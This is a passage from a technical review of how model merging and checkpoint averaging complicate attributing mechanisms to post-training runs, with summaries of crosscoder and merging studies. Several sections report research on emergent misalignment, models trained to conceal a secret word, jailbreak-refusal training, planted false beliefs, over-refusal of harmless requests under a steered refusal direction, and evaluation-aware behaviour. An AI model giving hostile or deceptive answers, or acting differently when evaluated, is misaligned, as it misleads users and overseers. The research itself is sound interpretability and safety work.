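The difference between base and release is also misleading when only run A has the circuit, because the difference is 0.25 even though run A raised the circuit's strength by 1. A weak mechanism in a merged release is therefore poor evidence that every run trained it weakly.

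For the counterfactual sense, suppose leaving out one run means releasing the other parent unmerged. If only A has the circuit, leaving out B raises the circuit's strength from 0.25 to 1. With opposite parents, leaving out either run raises the strength from 0 to 1, so under this test each run would count as suppressing a circuit that it had built.

Identical parents have equal shares, but half of the total strength comes from their interaction. When the parents are (1, 0) and (0, 1), all of the strength comes from their interaction.

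### How likely is cancellation?

Two training runs can build the same circuit with opposite signs. An attention head uses one matrix to read information and another to write it, and multiplying both by −1 leaves the head's output unchanged. This is a simple case of the continuous symmetries that Raffel and colleagues mention, which transformers have in addition to the symmetry of reordering units.

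A shared start makes the outcome much less likely, because even a weak version of the circuit in the starting model can give all the runs the same sign. In the toy circuit, training that rewards a larger product pushes a up in proportion to b, and b up in proportion to a. At (0, 0) there is no push, so random noise eventually moves the weights off zero and determines whether they go toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1). From (0.1, 0.1), training pushes every run toward (1, 1), and only noise large enough to make a + b negative early on could send one the other way.

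Pre-trained models contain traces of many mechanisms, and the success of model soups suggests that merging fine-tuned models rarely cancels their changes on a large scale. Individual weights can still change in opposite directions, but cancelling a whole circuit requires coordinated reversals in several places. The risk of cancellation is probably greatest for mechanisms with no trace in the starting model, which are the ones researchers most want to attribute to post-training.

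### Signals that fade and interactions that persist

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, describe a more general loss of signal, which they found when merging networks that had different random starts. They split each layer's activations into a part that depends on the input and a constant part:

h_ℓ(x) = [h_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ(0)] + h_ℓ(0)

In a network made by averaging the weights of two eight-layer linear networks trained on images of digits, the input-dependent part of the activations shrank toward zero from layer to layer. The constant part, produced by the bias terms, came to dominate, so the network gave nearly the same output for every image. The same pattern appeared in deeper, nonlinear image models.

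This happens partly because averaging mismatched weights makes them smaller, so the input signal shrinks at each layer. If each layer passed on 70 percent of the signal, only about 6 percent would remain after eight layers. A bias added near the end passes through few layers and hardly shrinks. Qu and Horvath removed much of the problem by scaling the signal back up. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer's weights, also made merging easier.

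This general collapse is unlikely when merging chat models, because they have residual connections and a shared starting point. But averaging task vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so a new circuit that spans several layers could weaken while the rest of the model works normally.

Interactions between parents do not fade in the same way. In Zhu's merged models, about 70 percent of the interaction at each layer came from earlier layers, and each late layer amplified what it received by about 8 percent. When Zhu deleted the interaction at the third or eighth of 28 layers, later layers rebuilt it almost completely, in nearly the same direction. After deletion at layer 20, it still returned to 84 percent of its original size. An interaction measured at one layer may therefore have started earlier, and ablating it at an early layer can make it look unimportant.

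Zhu also found that deleting the interaction at every position did not restore coding ability in merges where it had collapsed. The damage came from the task vectors' separate effects, which were too large. A failed merge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its parents conflict.

The number of parents also matters. On prompts in an instruction format, the ratio of the interaction to the separate effects was 0.003 with two task vectors and 0.82 with six. Averaging six parents would give each a coefficient of 1/6, which should weaken such interactions. Even so, a result from a two-parent merge may not hold for a release like Command A, which merged six experts at a time.

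### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Checkpoint averaging should be a much weaker confound. Near the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate toward zero, so successive checkpoints differ less and less. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging checkpoints consistently improved models while the learning rate was constant, but that the gains fell sharply once it began to decay. The paper links this drop to reduced diversity among the checkpoints.

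In the toy circuit, averaging the parents' strengths gives a close estimate of the merged model's strength when the parents are similar, because the error depends on the product of two differences and shrinks very fast as the parents converge. If two late checkpoints have weights (1, 1) and (0.98, 0.96), the merged model has a strength of 0.9702, and the average of the parents' strengths is 0.9704. Meta averaged checkpoints from Llama 3's annealing phase, when the learning rate fell to zero, and the result is probably close to the run's final checkpoint for the same reason.

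This reasoning fails if the developer averages checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate, a method that Raffel and colleagues also mention. The checkpoints then differ more from each other, and the released model may not be close to any of them. Researchers can still safely attribute a mechanism to the run as a whole, but it is harder to determine when during the run the mechanism formed.

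A circuit can also move to different components during a training run. Tigges and colleagues found several examples in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. One attention head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped continue sequences such as numbers and weekdays, lost that role toward the end of training as a head in the last layer took it up.

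Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm for completing sentences with the right name persisted when individual heads changed roles. They measured how much each step of the algorithm depended on the expected type of head. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step, and they didn't shift sharply when heads changed roles.

Averaging checkpoints from before and after such a handover could weaken a circuit that every checkpoint had at full strength. Suppose one head goes from (1, 1) to (0, 0) while another goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the average, both heads have weights of (0.5, 0.5), so each has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and together they have half the original strength. The same could happen with two separate DPO runs that built the same algorithm in different heads. A researcher who compared the release with either parent, head by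 head, would find that a strong component had weakened and a new one had appeared, though neither run trained the model to make that change.

Handovers are probably uncommon within a short window of late checkpoints, especially in large models. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models generally had more stable circuits, although the components of one circuit, which chooses gendered pronouns, changed considerably even late in training. These comparisons covered only pre-training and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the rate of such changes during SFT or DPO could differ.

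## What experiments show about which abilities and representations survive

Most merging experiments measure what the merged model can do. A few look at its activations or attention heads, which are closer to the mechanisms that attribution claims are about.

### Behaviours that nobody trained for

Fine-tuning often produces behaviours the developer did not intend, and researchers most want to find the origin of these behaviours. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies how merging affects them.

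The researchers merged LoRA adapters (the added matrices) and kept the base model's weights frozen. For each adapter, they measured one behaviour it was trained for and one it was not.

Their main example is emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, often starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions too, for instance about what it would do as ruler of the world. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, and combined each with a partner:

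ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_adapter + λΔW_partner

ΔW is an adapter's weight change and λ is the partner's coefficient. The partner was either the other misaligned adapter or a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task and rescaled to match the size of the first adapter's weight changes. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained. With a misaligned partner, 100 percent is the weighted average of the two parents' misalignment rates.

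| Partner's coefficient | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |

At an equal mix, merging with a misaligned partner kept 95 percent on Qwen and 92 percent on Llama, while merging with a benign partner kept 0 or 1 percent. Across every mixture of two misaligned parents, the figure stayed between 83 and 96 percent.

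When both parents are misaligned, broad misalignment in the merged model is overdetermined. The financial run would have produced the behaviour even without the medical run, so finding bad medical advice in the training records would identify a plausible cause but not a necessary one.

When a model is merged with a benign partner, the likely mistake is a false negative, which means missing an effect that training had. The medical training run did produce broad misalignment, but someone comparing the base model with the equal mix would find almost none.

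### The untrained behaviour disappears first

Zhou and Rodolà merged four adapters with a benign partner at seven mixing levels. In 22 of the 28 cases, the narrow behaviour the adapter was trained on survived significantly better than the broad misalignment it was not trained on. Broad misalignment never survived significantly better. Most of the other six cases were at the ends of the range, where merging either had little effect or removed both behaviours. With a coefficient of 0.4 for the benign partner, for example, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37 percent of its bad medical advice but only 10 percent of its broad misalignment.

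Two more benign adapters, one trained on mathematics and the other on retrieval, gave the same pattern. Without rescaling, the mathematics adapter still gave this pattern, but a 10 percent share of the retrieval adapter was enough to remove both behaviours at once.

Merging multiplies an adapter's whole weight change by a single coefficient, so the coefficient cannot explain why two behaviours from the same adapter fade at different rates. Broad misalignment may fade faster because it depends on more changes working together, like the toy circuit whose strength fell to a quarter when its weights were halved. Zhou and Rodolà offer evidence for a related idea, that the adapter stores the trained behaviour more redundantly than the untrained one. They deleted random entries from individual adapters without merging them. With 60 percent of the entries left, the Qwen adapters kept roughly 30 percent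 of the trained behaviour and at most about 10 percent of the untrained one.

In the Qwen medical adapter, keeping the largest quarter of the entries preserved 86 percent of the trained behaviour and 74 percent of the untrained one, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The untrained behaviour therefore does not sit in many tiny weight changes that merging erases.

For attribution, the result means that the visible effects of a training run in a merged model are a biased sample of all its effects. A merged model could pass a test for broad misalignment and still give the bad medical advice that one parent learned. A judge model assigned the scores, and a second judge model from another developer mostly agreed with it, as did one human annotator on 62 answers.

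### An ability that joint training produced

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging could produce an ability that the parent models mostly lack. They used activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks together. None was trained on the test task, extracting a secret word that a target model had learned to conceal.

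The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7 percent of cases, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5 percent. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2 and 12.6 percent across all the methods and coefficients the researchers tried. But the best merge reached 84 percent of the joint oracle's performance at classifying activations, a task one of the single-task oracles had been trained on.

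To see why, they looked for the weighted combination of the parents that came closest to the joint oracle's weight change:

minimize ‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_class − βΔW_prompt‖² over α and β

Every weighted merge of the two parents has the form αΔW_class + βΔW_prompt, so the minimum is the closest any such merge can get to the weight change from joint training. The best combination accounted for 37 percent of the squared length of the joint change in Qwen3-8B and 30 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for every module raised this only to 40 and 33 percent. Most of the joint change lay in directions that neither parent had moved in. Cancellation between the parents' changes does not explain the gap, because those changes were nearly perpendicular.

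These percentages are weak evidence on their own. Even Ramé and colleagues' runs with different prompt orders had nearly perpendicular task vectors, so a second run of the joint training might also lie largely outside the parents' span. The behavioural test is more convincing. The closest combination of the parents scored 9.7 percent on the secret-word task, and the score rose almost linearly to 23.7 percent as the researchers added the missing component back. The final score was guaranteed, because restoring the whole component recreates the joint oracle. But the base model scored zero when they added only this component to it, so the component works only together with what the parents supply.

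The joint oracle's ability therefore comes from training on the two tasks together, and dividing the credit between the datasets would not be meaningful. Zhou and Rodolà conclude more generally that merging cannot create an ability of this kind. One ability is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and their best merge did score about three points above the better parent. Still, the result makes it less likely that a strong mechanism in a merged model came from two parents that both lacked it.

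### Scores between the parents, information above both

Probe results can differ from behavioural results. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) used five methods to merge the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its Math version and, separately, with its Coder version. On benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and scientific knowledge, the better merges mostly scored between their two parent models. The worst methods, TIES alone and DARE combined with TIES, often produced merges that scored below both parents.

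They then trained linear classifiers on each model's last layer to predict linguistic properties, using more than 160 tasks. The merges often beat both parents, especially on morphology (the structure of words) and syntax. Nearly every method produced this gain in the Instruct and Math merges.

First appearance would date part of this gain to the merge if decodable information counted as a mechanism, but the model need not use what a probe can decode, and Sigrist and Waldis did no ablations to check. Averaging may only have made existing information easier for a linear classifier to separate, without any later computation depending on it. The correlations they report between probed properties and benchmark performance support this objection, since even the strongest, for morphology and syntax, were only 0.14 to 0.33.

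### How long the parents trained

The effect of a training run on a merged model can also depend on when the developer stopped the run. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned image and language models for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged specialists trained for the same number of steps. Fully fine-tuned T5 specialists improved from an average accuracy of 78.2 percent at 256 steps to 81.9 percent at 2,048, but their merges lost at least 2.4 points over the same period under every method except plain averaging. Merged adapters lost more accuracy, with image-model adapters merged using TIES falling over 16 points between 128 and 2,048 steps.

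Horoi and colleagues trace the loss to memorization of difficult examples. For each image dataset, they trained 40 models that each left out some of the examples, and compared the models' confidence in the correct answer c for an example x at step t:

mem(x, t) = mean c_t(x) with x in the training set − mean c_t(x) without it

The score applies the counterfactual sense of attribution to a single example. It rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for the hardest examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Merging then undid much of this learning. The hardest 30 percent of examples made up more than half of those that the specialists classified correctly but the merged model did not. An influence traceable to one training example in a parent model is therefore among the least likely to survive merging.

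A later study complicates the advice to stop training early. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They saved each adapter at points ranging from a quarter to five times the training length that gave the lowest loss on held-out data. Plain averages had lost 14 to 23 points by the end of that range, but TIES merges were best when the adapters had trained well past the point of lowest loss.

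The two studies disagree about TIES. They agree about plain averaging only for adapters, because in Horoi and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models it was the only method that longer training did not hurt. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and larger adapters may explain the difference. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so there is no general rule for how training length affects what survives merging.

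### The same method can preserve or erase

Kozodoi and colleagues also measured how often their merged models refused harmful requests. At 4 billion parameters, a TIES merge refused 68.5 percent of them, while plain averages never exceeded 25.5 percent. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, TIES reduced misalignment the most. With a benign partner at a coefficient of 0.1, the Qwen medical adapter kept 48 percent of its broad misalignment under TIES and 85 percent under linear merging.

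The number of parents probably explains part of the difference. A plain average of five adapters cuts each one's changes to a fifth, whereas TIES can keep some at full size. In a two-parent merge where one adapter has a coefficient of 0.9, TIES has almost no dilution to prevent, but its trimming and voting can still remove useful changes. The behaviours differed too, so this explanation is only a guess.

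Selecting what to merge can also remove a behaviour. Greedy soups refused about as rarely as plain averages. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that greedy selection sometimes left out the safety adapter because it lowered accuracy on other tasks. If so, a weak refusal mechanism in the released model would reflect the developer's choice of benchmark, and researchers could not use it to judge how well safety training had worked.

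### Parents without distinct roles

The merges above mostly combine specialists, but Google describes the Gemma 2 runs as differing only in their hyperparameters. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied merges somewhat closer to Gemma 2's in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models and merged between 2 and 12 at a time. The fine-tunes had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes.

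Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their starting model on average across 16 benchmarks. When the researchers used task arithmetic to merge six or more fine-tunes, every merged model beat the starting model on average, and merging all 12 gave an average gain of about 1 percent. Merging with TIES produced a much smaller gain.

A merged model can be better than its starting point even though most of its parents are worse. The gain might come from abilities the parents contribute, or from averaging out damage that separate training runs did to different parts of the model. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would involve a new mechanism to trace. Fine-tunes by unrelated developers also differ from each other far more than runs of one company's recipe do, so the small gain doesn't predict what happened in Gemma 2.

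### Predicting which merges fail

Recent results cast doubt on whether the geometry of the task vectors predicts what survives a merge. If it did, researchers could estimate each parent's contribution from the weights alone. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialists at a time with five methods. In a plain average of Qwen2.5-7B specialists, accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent on judging the sentiment of sentences, but from 78.9 to 19.7 percent on a task about what pronouns refer to.

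The combination of tasks predicted these collapses much better than the merging method did, although DARE was clearly worse than the other methods on several models. The losses correlated strongly with differences between the parents' hidden states, but had almost no correlation with conflicts between the weight changes, such as opposite signs. This is partly because if two parents' activations for the same input are a distance Δ apart, any point between them is at least Δ/2 from one of the two.

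This fits poorly with Horoi and colleagues' explanation that conflicts between weight changes make merges worse. They showed that these conflicts increase and merges get worse with more training, but this correlation doesn't establish that the conflicts are the cause.

Zhu compared merging methods on coding and mathematics and reached a compatible result. The interaction between parents, measured in the model's output probabilities, did not indicate which method preserved the most ability. In a small model, TIES appeared by this measure to cause the most interference, yet it preserved behaviour best. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and the specialist's ranked the methods correctly in both that model and a 7-billion-parameter model. Measuring that distance requires running the specialist, so an outsider who has only the released model cannot do it.

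### Features followed into a merge

Many of these experiments used adapters, which usually leave parts of the network such as the embeddings unchanged, and all of them measured behaviour, probe accuracy or distances. One study, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024), has followed dictionary features from two parent models into fully merged weights. Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories, and merged the two copies with SLERP.

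The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from one model's activations, for each of the four models. They counted two features as the same if their activity on 3 million tokens correlated above 0.8. By this standard, 1,210 features of the merged model came from at least one parent. Of these, 481 were already in the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning.

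Horn and Elliott found close matches in all four models for a feature that responds to variable assignment, so the feature dates from the original training rather than from either fine-tuning run. A feature for Python exceptions was lost earlier: its closest match after fine-tuning on Lua had a correlation of only 0.41.

The matched features fill about 7 percent of each dictionary, which has room for 16,384. Merging did not necessarily destroy the rest, because Horn and Elliott trained each dictionary separately and on a different mixture of text, and separate dictionaries can split up the same activations in different ways. A match is therefore better evidence that a feature survived than a missing match is that it was lost. Even a match shows only that two features are active on the same text, and Horn and Elliott did not ablate features to see whether the merged model used them.

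### Attention heads followed into a merge

The experiment that comes closest to tracing a circuit is on attention heads. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. One learned to classify medical prompts into four levels of harm, with 77.0 percent accuracy. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and refused 88.0 percent of them.

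Merges with equal coefficients refused 81 to 85 percent of the jailbreaks but labelled at most 12.9 percent of the medical prompts correctly. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusal model was trained on far more data and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer, so equal coefficients gave the two models very unequal influence. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on as little data as the labelling model, labelling still collapsed under three of the four methods, so the difference in data does not fully explain the failure.

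Random guessing among four labels would score 25 percent, so the merged models must often have given no valid label. They may still have represented how harmful a prompt was but refused to answer.

Choudhary and colleagues then searched each model for a small set of heads it needed for its task, replacing every other head's output with that head's average output. The labelling model needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal model 63, with 46 in common. In the plain-average merge, 42 of the labelling model's 76 heads were still in the necessary set, although the merged model could barely label. They conclude that heads can survive a merge while their function is lost.

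The counts are close to what chance would give, though the conclusion may still be right. Two random sets of 76 and 63 heads out of 104 would share 46 on average, the number observed. The plain average needed 64 heads, and a random set of that size would include about 47 of the labelling model's 76. The search can also return different sets for the same model, and the researchers ran it only once per model. The clearest sign of a real difference is that the plain average still needed 14 of the 17 heads specific to refusal, but only 13 of the 30 specific to labelling.

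A list of necessary heads also doesn't show what each head computes or which other heads it interacts with. Tracing a circuit through a merge would require testing the same connections in both parent models and in the merged model. No published study appears to have done this for a named circuit.

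## Comparing base and chat models when the chat model is a merge

Many studies of how post-training changes a model's internals compare the published base and chat checkpoints. A crosscoder can give good evidence of how the two differ, but it cannot recover the steps that turned the base model into the chat model.

### How a crosscoder works

A researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder is a small network that learns to rebuild both sets of activations from one dictionary of features:

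h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j^base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j^chat + b_chat

For each token, the crosscoder computes an activation strength f_j(x) for each feature j, and most of these strengths are zero. Each strength is the same for both models, and only the directions d_j^base and d_j^chat differ.

Minder and colleagues applied this to layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 features, or latents as they call them. They classified each feature by the relative lengths of its two directions:

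Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Δ is 1 when the base direction has zero length and 0.5 when the two directions are equally long. A feature counted as chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, so its base direction could be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

### Two artifacts and a test for them

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) to the training loss for each feature.

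This penalty causes complete shrinkage, in which training removes the weak base version of a feature. The missing content then becomes part of the reconstruction error for the base model.

The other artifact, latent decoupling, can affect even strong features. Suppose both models have a feature with a direction of length 1, active at strength 2. Representing it as one shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Representing it as a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature adds (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 4, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of them, the two features were mostly active on different text. For those pairs, post-training seems to have changed when the model uses the direction rather than the direction itself.

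Their test for both problems, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of a feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_j^base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j^chat − h_base(x)‖²

β_j^chat is computed in the same way as β_j^base, and their ratio is ν_j = β_j^base/β_j^chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Running the same calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and running it on the reconstruction itself detects decoupling.

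They also trained crosscoders with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text (100 per token on average for Gemma). This removes the direct penalty on length. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features use two of the allowed activations where a shared feature would use one. The table gives the number of features that looked exclusive to the later model in each pair, and the percentage of these that latent scaling showed were not exclusive (ν above 0.6).

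| Models compared | Training between them | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Google's post-training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | Meta's post-training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | Meta's post-training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron 3 | medical fine-tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
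| two 1.5B Qwen reasoning models | reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

In the Gemma comparison, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder.

The last row is unusual because only one known kind of training separates the two models. It is weak evidence that reinforcement learning creates no new features, because the starting model could already reason at length and crosscoders tend to miss small differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the joint reconstruction loss favours features useful to both models. In their synthetic data, where they knew the right answer, crosscoders learned model-exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

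### The chat-specific features in Gemma 2

Several of the BatchTopK features concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, another on questions based on stereotypes, and a third just after the model has refused. Other features respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, requests for information the model cannot have (such as today's gold price), and how long an answer the user wants. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are mainly active on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's.

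Adding the harmful-request feature to the activations for "How do I make cheese?" made the chat model mention safety precautions and decline to give instructions. Adding the stereotype feature made it object to harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model then discussed making cheese anyway.

Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the difference between the models these features account for. They added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations at layer 13, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding chat-specific information should narrow the gap left by the unmodified base activations. Replacing the contributions of all the features closed 78 percent of this gap near the start of an answer and 59 percent over whole answers. When they ranked the top 3,176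 BatchTopK features by Δ, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of an answer and the lower half closed 6 percent.

This is good but incomplete causal evidence that the features matter in the released chat model. Over whole answers, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did.

Minder and colleagues attribute the features to chat-tuning, which they describe as typically SFT on conversations, and do not mention merging. But Gemma 2's chat model also went through RLHF, and Google averaged models during the process, though its report does not make clear when. The experiment cannot show that RLHF introduced the refusal features, though a reader who sees several of them might infer this.

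The claim that post-training introduced the features still holds after merging, as long as all the merged runs began at the published base model. "Introduced" may still be too strong because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

Merging can, however, affect which features count as chat-only. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the base model. If two training runs both increase it to 6, Δ is 0.92 and the feature is chat-only. If only one run increases it and the developer averages the two models, its length in the released model is about 3.5, assuming the activations average roughly as the weights do. Δ is then 0.86, which is below the chat-only threshold. A feature's absence from the chat-only list is therefore weak evidence that no run strengthened it.

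### Four mechanisms before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models without training a dictionary. Besides refusal, they studied factual knowledge, truthfulness and confidence.

To study knowledge, Du and colleagues patched activations from a true statement into a matching false one and recorded which layers and token positions moved the answer toward "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

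The direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as one trained on the Instruct model itself, differing by less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. Entropy neurons make a model's predictions more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. Eight of the ten identified in the Llama base model were also among the ten identified in the Instruct model, so these neurons probably do not explain why the two models differ in confidence.

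The refusal direction changed between the base and chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the chat model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero, while ablating the base model's direction only reduced them to 87 percent.

These results describe the released models well. But a mechanism that differs little between the base and chat models may still have changed during training, since one stage could have undone another's change, or merging could have cancelled opposite changes from two runs. This probably did not happen to the truthfulness direction, given how similar it is in every version tested, but comparing base and chat models cannot rule it out.

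The models also differ in how much the public knows about their training. The Instruct models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Qwen have been through several training stages. The Tülu 3 SFT model and a Mistral model fine-tuned on an earlier Tülu dataset each have one known stage and public data. Du and colleagues describe these SFT models as intermediate, but the Instruct models do not descend from them.

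In Du and colleagues' experiments, adding the base model's refusal direction made the Tülu SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but the Instruct model only 8 percent. They suggest that the DPO process used for Instruct may have reduced its tendency to refuse. However, the difference could equally come from Meta's SFT data, its earlier rounds of post-training or its model averaging, which they do not mention. Their comparison does support the claim that SFT on the Tülu data changed the refusal direction.

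### Comparisons across one known fine-tuning run

A crosscoder can support a much narrower attribution when only one fine-tuning run separates the two models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for this case, in which the changes may be too small to affect the usual reconstruction loss much. They add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

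L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_start) − (W_tuned − W_start)z‖²

Here z holds the feature strengths and each W holds one model's directions. The method reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and excludes them from this loss, so the other features have to account for the difference between the models. The training text includes answers written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

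They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For all ten, they found features that supported a causal explanation of the behaviour. A BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features yielded such features for four of them. In the baking example, the starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once they added the recovered feature to its activations.

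A control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No feature appeared exclusive to either copy, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This makes it less likely that the added loss produces spurious differences.

Several of these fine-tuning runs started from a vendor's chat model, which may itself be a merge. The main text of *Delta-Crosscoder* does not mention merging, but an earlier merge would not undermine the attribution to the fine-tuning run, because the run started from exactly those weights, after any averaging was finished.

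The stronger claim that fine-tuning created the behaviour from nothing is less well supported. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the broader misalignment, and adding it to the starting model also produced misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability was present but normally inactive. Success on these models also does not show that the method could separate SFT from RLHF in a finished chat model, where both stages occur between the same two checkpoints.

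Developers can compare more than two checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Outsiders rarely have the intermediate checkpoints to do the same.

### Why two endpoints cannot identify the parents

A better crosscoder would not solve this problem. Let τ be the difference between the released weights and the base weights, and suppose that the release is an equal average of two parents. For any vector v whatsoever,

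½[(τ + v) + (τ − v)] = τ

so parents with changes τ + v and τ − v give exactly the same release. For example, take a network with two weights and a released change of (1, 1). With v = (1, −1), the parents' changes are (2, 0) and (0, 2). With v = (0, 0), they are (1, 1) and (1, 1). Any method that uses only the base and released checkpoints has identical inputs in both cases, so it must give the same result for both.

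The two histories can still require opposite attributions. The toy circuit's strength is the product of its two weights. If the parents are (2, 0) and (0, 2), each has a strength of 0, but their merge, (1, 1), has a strength of 1, so the circuit first appeared in the merge. If both parents are (1, 1), each run built the whole circuit and the merge added nothing.

Knowing the merge coefficients is not enough to recover the parent models' task vectors from their weighted average τ. If two parents have coefficients w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, then for any vector v, the task vectors τ + v/w₁ and τ − v/w₂ also average to τ. With more parents, there are even more possibilities.

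Even without merging, the base and chat checkpoints alone would not show which weight changes came from SFT and which from DPO. Adding the SFT checkpoint would be enough to separate them. If the chat model merges two such training paths, the SFT checkpoint from one path would leave the changes in the other unknown, so the developer would have to publish more checkpoints.

### Could training stages leave recognizable traces?

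The best reply to this argument is that most of the parent pairs it allows would never come out of a real training run. If each training stage leaves a characteristic pattern in the weights, researchers might be able to recognize that stage's contribution without access to the parent models.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6 to 15 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO left 81.4 percent unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeats the comparison with a stricter treatment of rounding and reports 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged for reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT.

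The pattern is only easy to see next to the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. Suppose SFT leaves 10 percent of weights unchanged, DPO then leaves 80 percent unchanged, and the two choices of weights are independent. Compared with the base model, the release has these parts:

| Changed by | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 72% |
| SFT and DPO | 18% |
| DPO only | 2% |
| neither | 8% |

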